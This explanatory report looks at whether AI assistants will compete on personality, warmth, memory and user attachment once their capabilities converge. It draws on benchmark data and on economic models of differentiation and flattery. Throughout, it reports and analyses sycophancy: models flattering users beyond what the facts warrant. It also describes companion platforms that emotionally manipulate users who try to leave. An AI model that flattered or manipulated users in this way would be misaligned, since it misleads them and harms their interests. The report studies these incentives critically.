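# Competition on personality and emotional attachment among AI assistants as capabilities converge

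## What is the argument that AI assistants will compete on personality?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks in conversation with users. Their makers have competed largely on capability, meaning how well the underlying model does this work. If rival models do the tasks most users care about so similarly that buyers treat them as interchangeable (capability commoditization), ordinary customers will have to decide which assistant to keep for other reasons.

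Suppose a woman pays for two assistants for a month and uses both to plan meals, check a lease and prepare for a job interview. Both do these tasks well. One is friendly, remembers her nut allergy and asks afterwards how the interview went. The other is brisk and remembers nothing from earlier conversations. She cancels the brisk one, though she would struggle to name an answer it got wrong.

Several technology executives and investors expect choices like hers to decide much of the consumer market. A company that wins customers through personality has a reason to make its assistant pleasant, flattering and hard to leave, whether or not the customer is better off. That would be a failure of alignment, which is the degree to which a model pursues what its users and developers would want on reflection rather than a measurable stand-in for it.

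### How an assistant acquires a personality

Personality here means the tone, warmth, candour and humour that a model keeps across conversations. Developers shape it mainly in post-training, the second of two phases of training. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a large share of everything people have written. This produces a base model, which Pillay (2026), in *Why AI Systems Can’t Help Developing Personalities*, calls a non-specific simulator. It can continue a sermon or a flame war in a fitting voice. Post-training then steers it towards one character, the helpful assistant. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports in *The persona selection model* that it trains this character to respond warmly and empathetically, but that a human-like manner also appears by default because the model has learned from human writing.

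Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes one way to steer a model's personality. Staff wrote a list of traits in the first person, including a commitment to telling people the truth even when they would rather hear something else. For each trait, Claude wrote relevant messages that a user might send, drafted several replies, and ranked them by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic then trained a second model on those rankings and used it to adjust Claude, while researchers checked how each trait affected its behaviour. The process used no ratings from users. Preference training more commonly starts from people's ratings of replies, so the raters' tastes help set the personality. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of this kind to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users so heavily.

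Companies can also set a manner more cheaply, with written instructions that the model reads before the conversation, but the resulting personality is less stable. Lambert's *Lecture 13*, from a 2026 course on post-training, describes tests in which researchers told models to break character. Models that had their personality only from instructions dropped it easily, while those with a trained personality kept it. Training doesn't fully determine a personality either. According to Pillay, companies can at best set limits, and the model fills in the rest, sometimes drifting into another character over a long or emotional conversation.

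Memory is stored information about a user that an assistant carries from one conversation to the next. When OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, the system kept short notes about a user and gave them to the model at the start of each new conversation instead of training the model on them, so the model stayed the same for everyone. *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now* (Metz, 2024) gave an avocado allergy and a liking for bullet points in meeting notes as examples of what ChatGPT might remember. By 2025, Google and OpenAI were letting their assistants draw on users' past conversations as a whole, according to *The Memory Wars* (2025).

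### Warmth, sycophancy, memory and attachment

In everyday conversation, people tend not to distinguish between these four. The table gives an invented reply for each, addressed to a man who plans to quit his job and open a café on three months' savings.

| Term | Meaning | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Friendly, caring and empathetic expression | "I can hear how much you want this. I'm worried about the money, though: three months won't get you through a slow winter." |
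| Sycophancy | Agreeing with, validating or flattering a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant | "You were born to do this. Trust your gut and hand in your notice." |
| Memory | Stored information about a user, carried between conversations | "In March you put the rent at 2,400 a month. Is that still the figure?" |
| Emotional attachment | A user's felt bond with an assistant or a particular model, shown by distress at its loss or change | "I'll miss our evenings once you're busy. Do you have to go already?" |

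Attachment belongs to the user, so no reply can contain it. The last example only courts it.

The warm reply disagrees with him. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) makes the more general point that a system can stay amiable while correcting facts or declining requests. In a small demonstration from Lambert's lecture, researchers trained one Llama model into several personalities and asked each where to buy steroids. The caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all refused. A reply can also be sycophantic without being warm, such as a curt "correct" in answer to a false claim.

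Warmth is harder to distinguish from sycophancy when being kind involves withholding bad news. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Deference conveyed through tone or by avoiding criticism averaged only 0.21, and individual experts differed widely. Ye and colleagues also cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic, so a company that wants only the warmth may have to work to prevent flattery.

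An assistant that remembers the café owner's earlier figures can notice when he revises them too optimistically, but it can also use what it remembers to tailor its praise to him. Attachment does not depend on memory. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* lists emotional dependency among the risks of human-like traits even in systems that store nothing about the user. Attachment is also not always harmful. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) distinguishes a secure bond, which rests on reliable support, from anxious reassurance-seeking and from the urge to look after a companion that seems to be in distress. Replies that say the AI's feelings will be hurt, like the one in the table, appeal to that urge. The same paper cites an audit of five large companion platforms, whose main product is a relationship with an AI character.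 The audit found that all five used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. General assistants sell a different product, so the audit is better evidence that they could do this than that they usually do.

### The argument in five steps

Assembled from its various proponents, the argument runs as follows, with the observation that would refute each step.

1. Rival models come to do everyday tasks about equally well. A lasting lead that ordinary users noticed, and followed from one product to another, would refute this.
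2. Companies that can no longer win on capability look for other ways to differ, and personality is a leading candidate. This fails if they fight over price, distribution or business software and leave personality alone.
3. Users reward warmth, flattery and memory. Trials in which people with a cooler, franker or more forgetful version came back just as often would count heavily against it.
4. Memory and attachment make leaving costly. If people with long histories and strong feelings moved to a better rival as readily as newcomers do, it would be false.
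5. Companies therefore train and design for these traits, at the expense of honesty and users' longer interests. The contrary evidence would be companies under heavy competition making their assistants less flattering, and holding to that when usage fell.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has endorsed a version of the argument's starting point. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Altman predicted that most models outside the very leading edge "will commoditize pretty quickly", and guessed that in five years a site with a billion daily users would be worth more than the best model. In December he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, that the main thing consumers wanted was "not more IQ", although business customers still wanted it. This narrower claim can hold even if frontier models keep improving fast, provided that consumers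 do not need the improvements. Altman has an interest in making it, since OpenAI's clearest lead is in its number of users.

Convergence in capability does not necessarily lead to competition on personality. *How will OpenAI compete?*, an analyst's essay from February 2026, accepts that about half a dozen organisations ship models of roughly equal capability, and expects competition to shift to brand and distribution, where Google and Meta are strong. It compares models to web browsers, which were so hard to tell apart that Microsoft could win the market through distribution. Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expects AI labs to escape commoditization by moving into products built on models, and worries about business customers being locked in. Both accounts are compatible with personality being only a minor factor in competition.

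Some experimental evidence suggests that users like flattery. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked with a sycophantic model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. This is a stated intention, which is much weaker evidence than a cancelled subscription. Users' tastes can also reach developers indirectly. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* cites LM Arena, a public contest in which people choose between rival models, and argues that getting the "vibes" right now benefits even laboratories that do not want very engaging products. However, *How will OpenAI compete?* reports that 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. People who use an assistant so little may never notice its personality or give it much to remember.

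A switching cost is whatever a user loses in money, time, data or feeling by moving to a rival, and lock-in occurs when such costs keep someone with a product that is no longer the best for them. *The Memory Wars* calls AI memory the most potent lock-in mechanism yet created, ahead of business software, which is a bold claim about a feature that was then about eighteen months old. Attachment has at least produced visible protest. Lambert recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, the backlash led OpenAI to restore the old model for paying users within about a day. Those users were loyal to a model that OpenAI wanted to retire, which makes this kind of loyalty awkward for a company to cultivate.

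Flattering models would probably exist even without convergence in the market, because 88.7% of the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed regard preference training as the primary cause of sycophancy. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) says the commercial conflict arises later, when a developer knows about the sycophancy but leaves it alone because correcting it would reduce use of the product. A company's response to discovering sycophancy is therefore better evidence of that conflict than the sycophancy itself. Harm to users also needs separate proof, because in the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a sycophantic chatbot still made people's choices less polarised, on average across participants and tasks.

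### Where the idea came from

Inflection, a start-up led by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, competed on warmth before the models' capabilities had converged. Its chatbot Pi, released in May 2023, listened and asked questions but did not write code or essays. It kept track of at least 100 turns of conversation even after the user had logged out, whereas ChatGPT at the time started afresh with every chat. Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, doubted whether this would be enough against more useful rivals. Pi reached one million daily users before Microsoft hired most of the team in 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In 5 Years, Everyone Will Have an AI Companion, Says Mustafa Suleyman*. Because Pi did so much less than its competitors, we can learn little from it about how equally capable assistants would compete.

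The launch of ChatGPT's memory turned attention to lock-in. *Memory is a Crappy Moat*, a 2024 strategy newsletter from Forests Over Trees, reported that analysts already saw the feature as a "moat", or lasting protection against rivals. They reasoned that a user who tries an impressive new model finds that she has to coach it from scratch and goes back to the old one. The newsletter disagreed, arguing that users care about privacy, that regulators may force companies to let people take their data with them, and that the large technology firms hold email and browsing histories that no chatbot company can match.

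A personal blog post of 13 May 2024, *GPT-5* (2024), makes most of the argument in a few lines. Its author wrote that models were becoming less distinct and that people switched from GPT-4 to Claude overnight. The post recommends a strategy of making ChatGPT harder to leave through stored chats, customised instructions and an AI companion with whom the user builds a relationship. It does not discuss how this would affect users.

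*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic are using differing approaches*, Criddle's 2024 report for the Financial Times, described teams at the three companies working on their assistants' personalities, or "model behaviour". According to OODA Loop's summary, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to take an objective point of view, while Anthropic designed Claude to be honest about its leanings and open to other views. Anthropic's own 2024 account presented character as a matter of alignment rather than a commercial feature, and called "an excessive desire to be engaging" an undesirable trait. Lambert, who has trained such personalities himself, remarks that in practice character training often looks more like a tool for retaining users than for safety.

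By 2025 the commercial reading had a prominent advocate in Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft's AI division. In an interview with Kantrowitz, *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*, he said that assistants would differ by personality and called his staff "personality engineers". He flatly denied that models had reached saturation, so his forecast does not depend on capabilities leveling off. He also said that Copilot would turn away romantic advances even if rivals gained by accepting them. A post from GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, predicts that most leading laboratories will turn to memory as a defense against competitors as raw capabilities level off. This is an investor's opinion, and the post includes no test of whether users stay.

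In a December 2025 interview with Altman, Kantrowitz described memory as a potential moat. Altman said that people like a chatbot to get to know them and be warm and supportive, and that more people wanted a bond with it than he had expected. He said ChatGPT would not press anyone into an exclusive relationship, but he was convinced that some of his competitors' products would.

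## Have the leading models become interchangeable?

The first step of the argument requires rival models to be about equally capable. Three companies can all improve quickly and still sell much the same thing in any given month, so Suleyman's denial that models have reached saturation doesn't settle whether rivals are level.

The broadest measure of how close the leading models are in capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number per model. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, and scores can change slightly when Epoch adds new results.

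### The gap between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). On a second composite index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, in September. The table gives the ECI of each company's best released model. The earlier rows come from Epoch AI's records.

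| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | First to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 126.2 | 121.1 | 116.9 | 9.3 |
| End of June 2024 | 128.8 | 130.0 | 127.2 | 2.8 |
| End of 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 135.2 | 8.4 |
| End of 2025 | 155.1 | 150.0 | 153.1 | 5.1 |
| October 2026 | 169 | 169 | 166 | 3 |

The gap between models is easier to judge in time than in points. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year among the older kind of model, and has risen by 14 a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At those rates, the gap at the end of 2023 equalled about a year and a half of progress, and the three-point gap in October 2026 equalled about eleven weeks. Three points is also roughly the margin of error that Epoch gives for the strongest models of summer 2026.

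The gap has not narrowed steadily, however. The three companies were as close in points in June 2024 as they are now, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reopened the gap within six months.

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held first place for 23 days in late 2025, which coincided with a "code red" at OpenAI. But an OpenAI model topped Epoch's records for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and June 2026, and in April 2026 OpenAI's best model was seven points ahead of Google's. This fairly lasting lead counts against step 1 for anyone who could notice it, though part of it came from "Pro" models, for which OpenAI charges more.

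### Open-weight models

Any hosting company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, which limits what the maker of an equally good closed model can charge. This pressure was weak in 2023. In Epoch AI's records, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4's original score was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap seems to have stopped shrinking for now.

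Four months may underestimate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public test questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. The lag also varies by field. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report six to seven months, close to the four to seven that the UK's AI Security Institute found, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

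### Everyday questions

Differences between models matter in the consumer market only if people can notice them. The nearest thing to a test of this is LM Arena, where voters compare two models' replies side by side. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with a score of 1,503, while the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464. Under the standard formula for such ratings, the leader should win 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) of the votes between them, which is only about 56%. Someone using a single assistant at home has no second reply to compare it with, and would probably notice less of a difference.

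A much-repeated claim is based on the same figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, has a section on convergence at the frontier. The Next Web cites the report for a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2.7% matches the 39-point Arena difference divided by the lower score, but that percentage means very little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. The 2023 figures are differences in benchmark results, so although the gap has surely narrowed, comparing them with the 2.7% doesn't show by how much. Arena voters also respond to a reply's manner, so a close vote there doesn't isolate capability.

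OpenAI's own product range supports the same conclusion as the votes. In May 2026 it released GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 143.6 in Epoch AI's records. That is 15 points below the full GPT-5.5, a difference five times the October gap between companies. OpenAI presumably thinks many users will accept a less capable model in exchange for a quick reply. If so, a three-point difference between rival companies is unlikely to make those users leave.

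### How a test can make models look alike

Epoch describes each benchmark with an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form, a model of capability c is expected to score 1/(1 + e^(−a(c − d))) on a test of difficulty d, where a sets how steep the curve is. Two imaginary models with capabilities of 155 and 165 are ten points apart, which is more than eight months of progress at the recent pace. If a is 0.3, they look nearly identical on an easy test (d = 140), scoring 98.9% and 99.9%, but they score 18% and 82% on a harder one (d = 160).

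Mantell and Stewart report that the best models now win over 90% of games at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while the other models tested win almost none.

Benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. Neither test can now measure how much better a stronger model is. This affects the ECI less because it gives more weight to the benchmarks that still separate models.

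But for a user whose tasks resemble the easy test, the assistants really are similar. If two assistants both convert a recipe correctly 99 times in 100, the one that can also do graduate mathematics is no more useful for that task.

### Demanding work

The leading models still perform differently on harder work, even when their overall scores are nearly equal. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a test, launched in June 2026, of whether the maintainer of a software project would accept changes written by an AI. A solution scores zero if it has any flaw that would lead the maintainer to reject it. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, GPT-5.5 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%, although the first two were within a point of each other on the ECI, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. In November, Anthropic reported that its new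 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on that version, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison.

Tax work shows a similar spread. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents search a client's records for problems the client may have missed, and an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking scheme. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 9.2% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra 4.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%, though Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tie on the ECI.

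The ranking of models also changes with the task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on software. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first across 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering. A professional who mostly does one kind of work therefore has a good reason, unrelated to personality, to prefer one model.

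Such customers also have reason to want better models than those now available. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. As long as that is true, companies can still win business by offering more capable models.

### Falling prices

If many sellers can supply the same thing, its price should fall, and the price of a fixed level of capability has fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score dropped by a factor of about five to ten each year. Epoch AI found that the price per token (a word or piece of a word) at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks.

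In July 2026, the investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that the cheapest leading open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost roughly 90% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. A version of V4 Flash from the end of July scored 154.4 on the ECI, a point above GPT-5.2. If DeepSeek kept its price, a customer satisfied with GPT-5.2's level of capability could buy it for about a tenth of the price eight months after GPT-5.2's release.

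Prices at the top have moved differently. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at two and a half times its predecessor's per-token price at the time, according to Artificial Analysis. Astra still did the index's tasks for about 40% of what Claude Fable 5.1 cost. Sellers of a true commodity cannot raise prices like this, and buyers do not usually find such a large difference in cost between two equally good products. Kan and colleagues remark that Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. The falling price of older capability and the high price of the newest fit a market that has commoditized from the bottom up. But falling prices can also reflect cheaper computing, so they are weaker evidence of interchangeability than the votes on Arena.

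### What could reopen the gap

Faster progress widens the score gap that a given delay produces, though it does not by itself make any company fall behind. A company three months behind would have trailed by 1.5 points at the old pace and now trails by 3.5. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score grew almost twice as fast as before.

A newer gap may be opening between the leading models. In November 2026 OpenAI published its base models' pretraining loss over time. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The evaluation organisation METR calculated from those figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If only OpenAI knows how to do this, it could pull well ahead. The data cover only OpenAI, so they cannot show whether Anthropic and Google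 have made the same gains.

Rankings of released models also leave out the stronger models that the leading laboratories have not put on sale. Epoch AI's records list one Google DeepMind system for mathematicians as unreleased. These unreleased models have little effect on customers' choices today because customers can't buy them, but they make next year's choices harder to predict.

The ECI compares models, but people use products, which also differ in their tools and distribution. An assistant that can read a user's calendar, or that comes installed on her phone, may be much more useful to her than an equally capable one that she has to open in a browser. These differences cast doubt on step 2 but don't affect step 1.

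### Where the premise holds, and for how long

The leading models are already close to interchangeable for someone who wants a letter explained, a trip planned or an email tidied up, but not for a software team handing over a day's work or an accountant who needs to find the one missed deduction. Many people use assistants for both kinds of task.

Companies can feel pressure to compete on personality and attachment even if their models are only temporarily equal. A company that expects to trail for three months, and then perhaps lead for three, has a strong interest in keeping its users while it is behind. Memory and affection built up while the products are level could keep those users from leaving. Frequent changes of leader may strengthen the motive, since each one gives customers an occasion to switch. A company confident of a large and lasting lead, on the other hand, could let its assistant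 be brisk with less risk of losing users.

The everyday tasks people give assistants may become harder. Disputing a bill over several weeks or managing a parent's care would be a long task with many chances to fail, much like the tasks on which the models still differ. If an assistant missed the deadline for appealing a bill, its user would have a reason to switch that its warmth could not easily outweigh.

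## What does economics predict when rival assistants become alike?

For everyday questions the leading assistants are already close substitutes, and economists have argued since the nineteenth century about what happens to sellers in that position. Joseph Bertrand argued in 1883 that price competition would eliminate their profits. Suppose two companies sell identical assistants that cost $8 a month per user to run, and both charge $20. If one drops its price to $19, every user moves to it. The other responds with $18, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $8. *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products* (Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1986) traces the debate from Bertrand to Harold Hotelling, who believed in 1929 that prices would stabilize if the products differed.

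The companies that host open-weight models compete in something like Bertrand's market. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined the market in which businesses pay for models by the token, and found 14 open models that each had at least ten hosts selling them. Even hosts of the same model were not perfect substitutes. When a host cut its price by 1%, its usage rose by only a little more than 1%, whereas in Bertrand's model a host that undercut its rivals would take every customer. That estimate covers only the short run, and hosts differ in speed and reliability. Closed models also kept more than 70% of the tokens despite costing about ten times as much as open ones with the same benchmark scores, so business buyers evidently pay for something besides those scores.

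### How differences keep prices up

Hotelling pictured buyers along a line. Here the line can stand for manner, with users who like a brisk assistant at the left end and users who like a chatty one at the right. Company A sits at the left end and company B at the right. A user pays the price and also puts up with a poor match, which bothers her more the further she is from the company she chooses. For someone at the opposite end, the poor match is as bad as paying t extra dollars a month. The user who is indifferent between the two companies sits at

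x = 1/2 + (p_B − p_A)/(2t)

and everyone to her left chooses A. If each user costs c to serve, A's profit per user in the market is (p_A − c)x. A higher price earns more from each customer but loses some of those near the middle. A's best price is (p_B + c + t)/2, and B's follows the same rule, so both end up charging

p = c + t.

With c = $8 and t = $12, the price is $20. Each company serves half the users and makes $12 on each of them, or $6 per user in the market. If one company cut its price to $19, its share would rise only to 54.2%, and its profit would fall to $5.96 per user in the market.

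The whole margin comes from t, the dollar amount by which users mind a poor match. If t were only $4, the price would be $12 and each company would earn $2. At t = 0, the price falls to cost, as in Bertrand's model. Both companies therefore gain when users care more about the difference between the assistants, even if neither assistant improves. A personality that some people love and others find grating has this effect. Memory and attachment can also protect a margin by making it harder for users to leave an assistant they already use.

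Hotelling expected the sellers to move towards the middle of the line to win more of each other's customers. D'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse showed in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (1979) that this argument fails because no stable pair of prices exists once the sellers are too close. If the annoyance of a poor match instead grows with the square of the user's distance from the seller, stable prices always exist and the sellers move to opposite ends. For two sellers placed symmetrically, the price is then c plus t times the distance between them. At the ends, this is again $20. At the quarter points, where the average user would get the best match, it is $14, and each company's profit falls from $6 to $3.

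All this depends on sellers being able to change their prices. According to the wiki entry *Hotelling (1929)*, two sellers with fixed prices have no price war to avoid, so both move towards the centre of the market, as parties do in a two-party election. For the many people who use assistants free of charge, the price is fixed at zero, so that part of the market may produce several similar, broadly likeable assistants instead of the distinct personalities that Suleyman forecasts.

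The line from brisk to chatty shows horizontal differentiation, in which buyers disagree about which product is better. Differentiation is vertical when all buyers agree, as most would in preferring an assistant that makes fewer mistakes. Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed in 1982 that vertical differences also soften price competition. If two companies sell products of equal quality, price competition eliminates their profits, so one of them does better by selling a worse product at a lower price to people who care less about quality.

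Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, argues that horizontal differences are particularly important to AI companies because leads in quality rarely last long among AI models. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, still used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had better "vibes" for coding, but adds that its brand or its fit with particular coding tools could explain the preference just as well. Google was also rationing access to the new Gemini model at the time.

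Role-play is a more direct case of people paying for character. In Demirer and colleagues' data, it made up about 15% of recent token use on OpenRouter, and most of it went to models considerably less capable than the best available. But translation shows the same pattern, so role-play customers may have just wanted a cheap model that was good enough.

### The flattery dilemma

Whether flattery can set an assistant apart depends on who likes it. If everyone does, flattery is a vertical improvement in users' eyes, like speed, but much easier to copy. Suppose it is worth $3 a month to every user and costs nothing to add, and prices stay at $20. If only company A flatters, the point at which users are indifferent between the two companies moves 3/24 of the line's length toward B, and A's share rises to 1/2 + 3/24 = 62.5%. A earns $7.50 per user in the market and B earns $4.50.

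The table gives these profits, together with those in a market where 40% of users dislike flattery as much as the others like it.

| | Everyone likes flattery | 40% dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company flatters | A $6.00, B $6.00 | A $6.00, B $6.00 |
| Only A flatters | A $7.50, B $4.50 | A $6.30, B $5.70 |
| Both flatter | A $6.00, B $6.00 | A $6.00, B $6.00 |

In the first market, A earns more by flattering users, whether B flatters them or is frank. Flattery raises A's profit from $6 to $7.50 if B is frank, and from $4.50 to $6 if B flatters. B faces the same choice, so both flatter and each earns $6, the same as if both were frank. Flattery no longer distinguishes either assistant, but a company that dropped it alone would earn only $4.50.

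This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but it is one in the strict sense only if flattery costs the companies something. If flattery is free, they just end up where they began. Suppose it costs each company 50 cents per user in complaints, lawsuits and lost reputation. Each then ends up with $5.75, less than if neither had started. Each would still choose to flatter as long as the cost stayed below $2.40 per user.

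Users gain $3 each by their own estimate. But if flattering advice also leads them into decisions that cost them an average of $5 a month, they are $2 worse off. If they never trace the loss to the assistant, neither company's profits reflect it.

When the companies can change their prices, the incentive to flatter is smaller but remains. If only one company flattered, it would charge $21 and earn $7.04, while its rival would charge $19 and earn $5.04.

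Rivals that expect to keep competing may also hold back from flattery. With the 50-cent cost, the first company to flatter gains $1.19 in the first month. If its rival copies it in the second, each then earns 25 cents a month less than before either flattered, which wipes out the first company's gain within five months. A patient company might abstain without any agreement if it trusts its rivals to do the same and can tell when one starts flattering. A company that badly needs users this quarter probably would not abstain.

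The available evidence looks much like the bottom row of the table. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested 54 models from eight companies with 60 standard messages, which asked for advice on a decision and mentioned which way the user was leaning. On average, every model gave more considerations in favour of the user's leaning than against it. The study found no significant rise in this bias since 2024. If flattery helps assistants compete, all the tested models already use it. But preference training could produce the same uniformity without competition, so we can infer little about the cause.

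The same experiment suggests why the race to flatter users might stop. When the researchers told a chatbot to be still more supportive, participants became 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. If some flattery is worth $3 to users and additional flattery is worth nothing, companies will not add more. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o had a larger effect, making participants about 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use the chatbot again.

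### When some users dislike flattery

In the right-hand column's market, 60% of users value flattery at $3 and 40% would pay $3 to avoid it, with both groups spread along the whole line. The first company to flatter wins 62.5% of the users who like it and 37.5% of those who don't, or 52.5% of everyone. Its gain shrinks from $1.50 to 30 cents. If flattery costs the companies nothing, both will still flatter, and the minority will have no frank assistant. But the incentive is now weak enough that a cost of more than 60 cents per user would keep both companies frank.

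The outcome changes again if some people would rather use no assistant than a flattering one. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who tried to suppress the flattery through the settings, felt this made the model less intelligent, and stopped using AI for emotional matters. Suppose 5% of all users, drawn from the 40%, refuse to use a flattering assistant.

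If both companies flatter, these people leave, and each company earns $5.70. A company that turns frank gains all of them and earns about $5.93. Its rival, still flattering, earns about $6.08, more than the $6 it would earn by turning frank too. The market therefore settles into one frank product and one flattering one, but only when between about 3% and 7% of people refuse. Below that range both companies flatter, and above it both are frank.

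A split is also more likely when the assistants differ in little else and companies can change their prices. If the assistants were identical apart from flattery (t = 0), two flattering companies would undercut each other until they charged only their cost of $8 and made no profit. A frank company could charge the 40% almost $11, because they would pay up to $3 more to avoid a flatterer selling at cost. It would make about $1.20 per user in the whole market, so convergence in capability can give one company a reason to be noticeably honest.

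Khan (2026), an economist, believes such a split has begun, and writes in *Lies, Damned Lies and AI Sycophancy* that casual users get sycophantic AI while users in finance, medicine and science are developing non-sycophantic systems at premium prices. The essay offers no data for this. The uniform results for the 54 models are evidence against a split among general-purpose models, but they do not cover specialised products built on those models.

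Unlike Hotelling's sellers, one company can offer both a flattering and a frank manner, either through a setting or by having the model adapt to each user. This would serve people who dislike flattery without a frank rival. But if every company did it equally well, users would again be choosing between identical products, and the price war would resume. One of the few differences left would be the information each assistant had about the user.

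### The precedent of competing newspapers

News is the closest precedent that economists have modelled in detail, since readers want information but also enjoy having their opinions confirmed. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like reports that fit their beliefs but dislike blatant slant. If the data show d and the reader believes b, the report that pleases him most is

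n = (φb + χd)/(φ + χ)

where φ measures his taste for confirmation and χ his dislike of slant. Suppose a man expects his café to take $10,000 a month, and the evidence points to $4,000. If φ and χ are equal, he would most like to be told $7,000. If he has no taste for confirmation, φ is zero and the best report is the accurate one.

When all readers share a belief, two competing newspapers slant exactly as much as a monopolist would. Readers pay less, since the price falls to cost, but what they read is no more accurate, even if more newspapers enter. When readers disagree, two newspapers divide them up and slant beyond their most extreme readers. If beliefs range evenly from −1 to 1, the newspapers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5. A newspaper that moved towards the centre would win readers but set off a price war. In Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006), Mullainathan remarks that as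 firms move outward "they insinuate themselves more with their customers".

Flattery seems closer to the case where readers share beliefs, since nearly everyone would like to hear that their plan is sound and that they were right in a family quarrel. If so, more competition should lower the price of assistants without making them more candid. Politics is closer to the case where readers are divided, so one might expect different assistants to suit different camps.

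Mullainathan and Shleifer find that in a divided market, a conscientious reader of both newspapers can still recover the truth, because each prints the facts that the other leaves out. This works less well with assistants, which can slant their answers separately for each user. Someone who asks a second assistant to check the first one's praise may find that both slant their answers in her favor. In the newspaper model, a reader of two papers slanted in the same direction learns only as much as the less slanted one reports.

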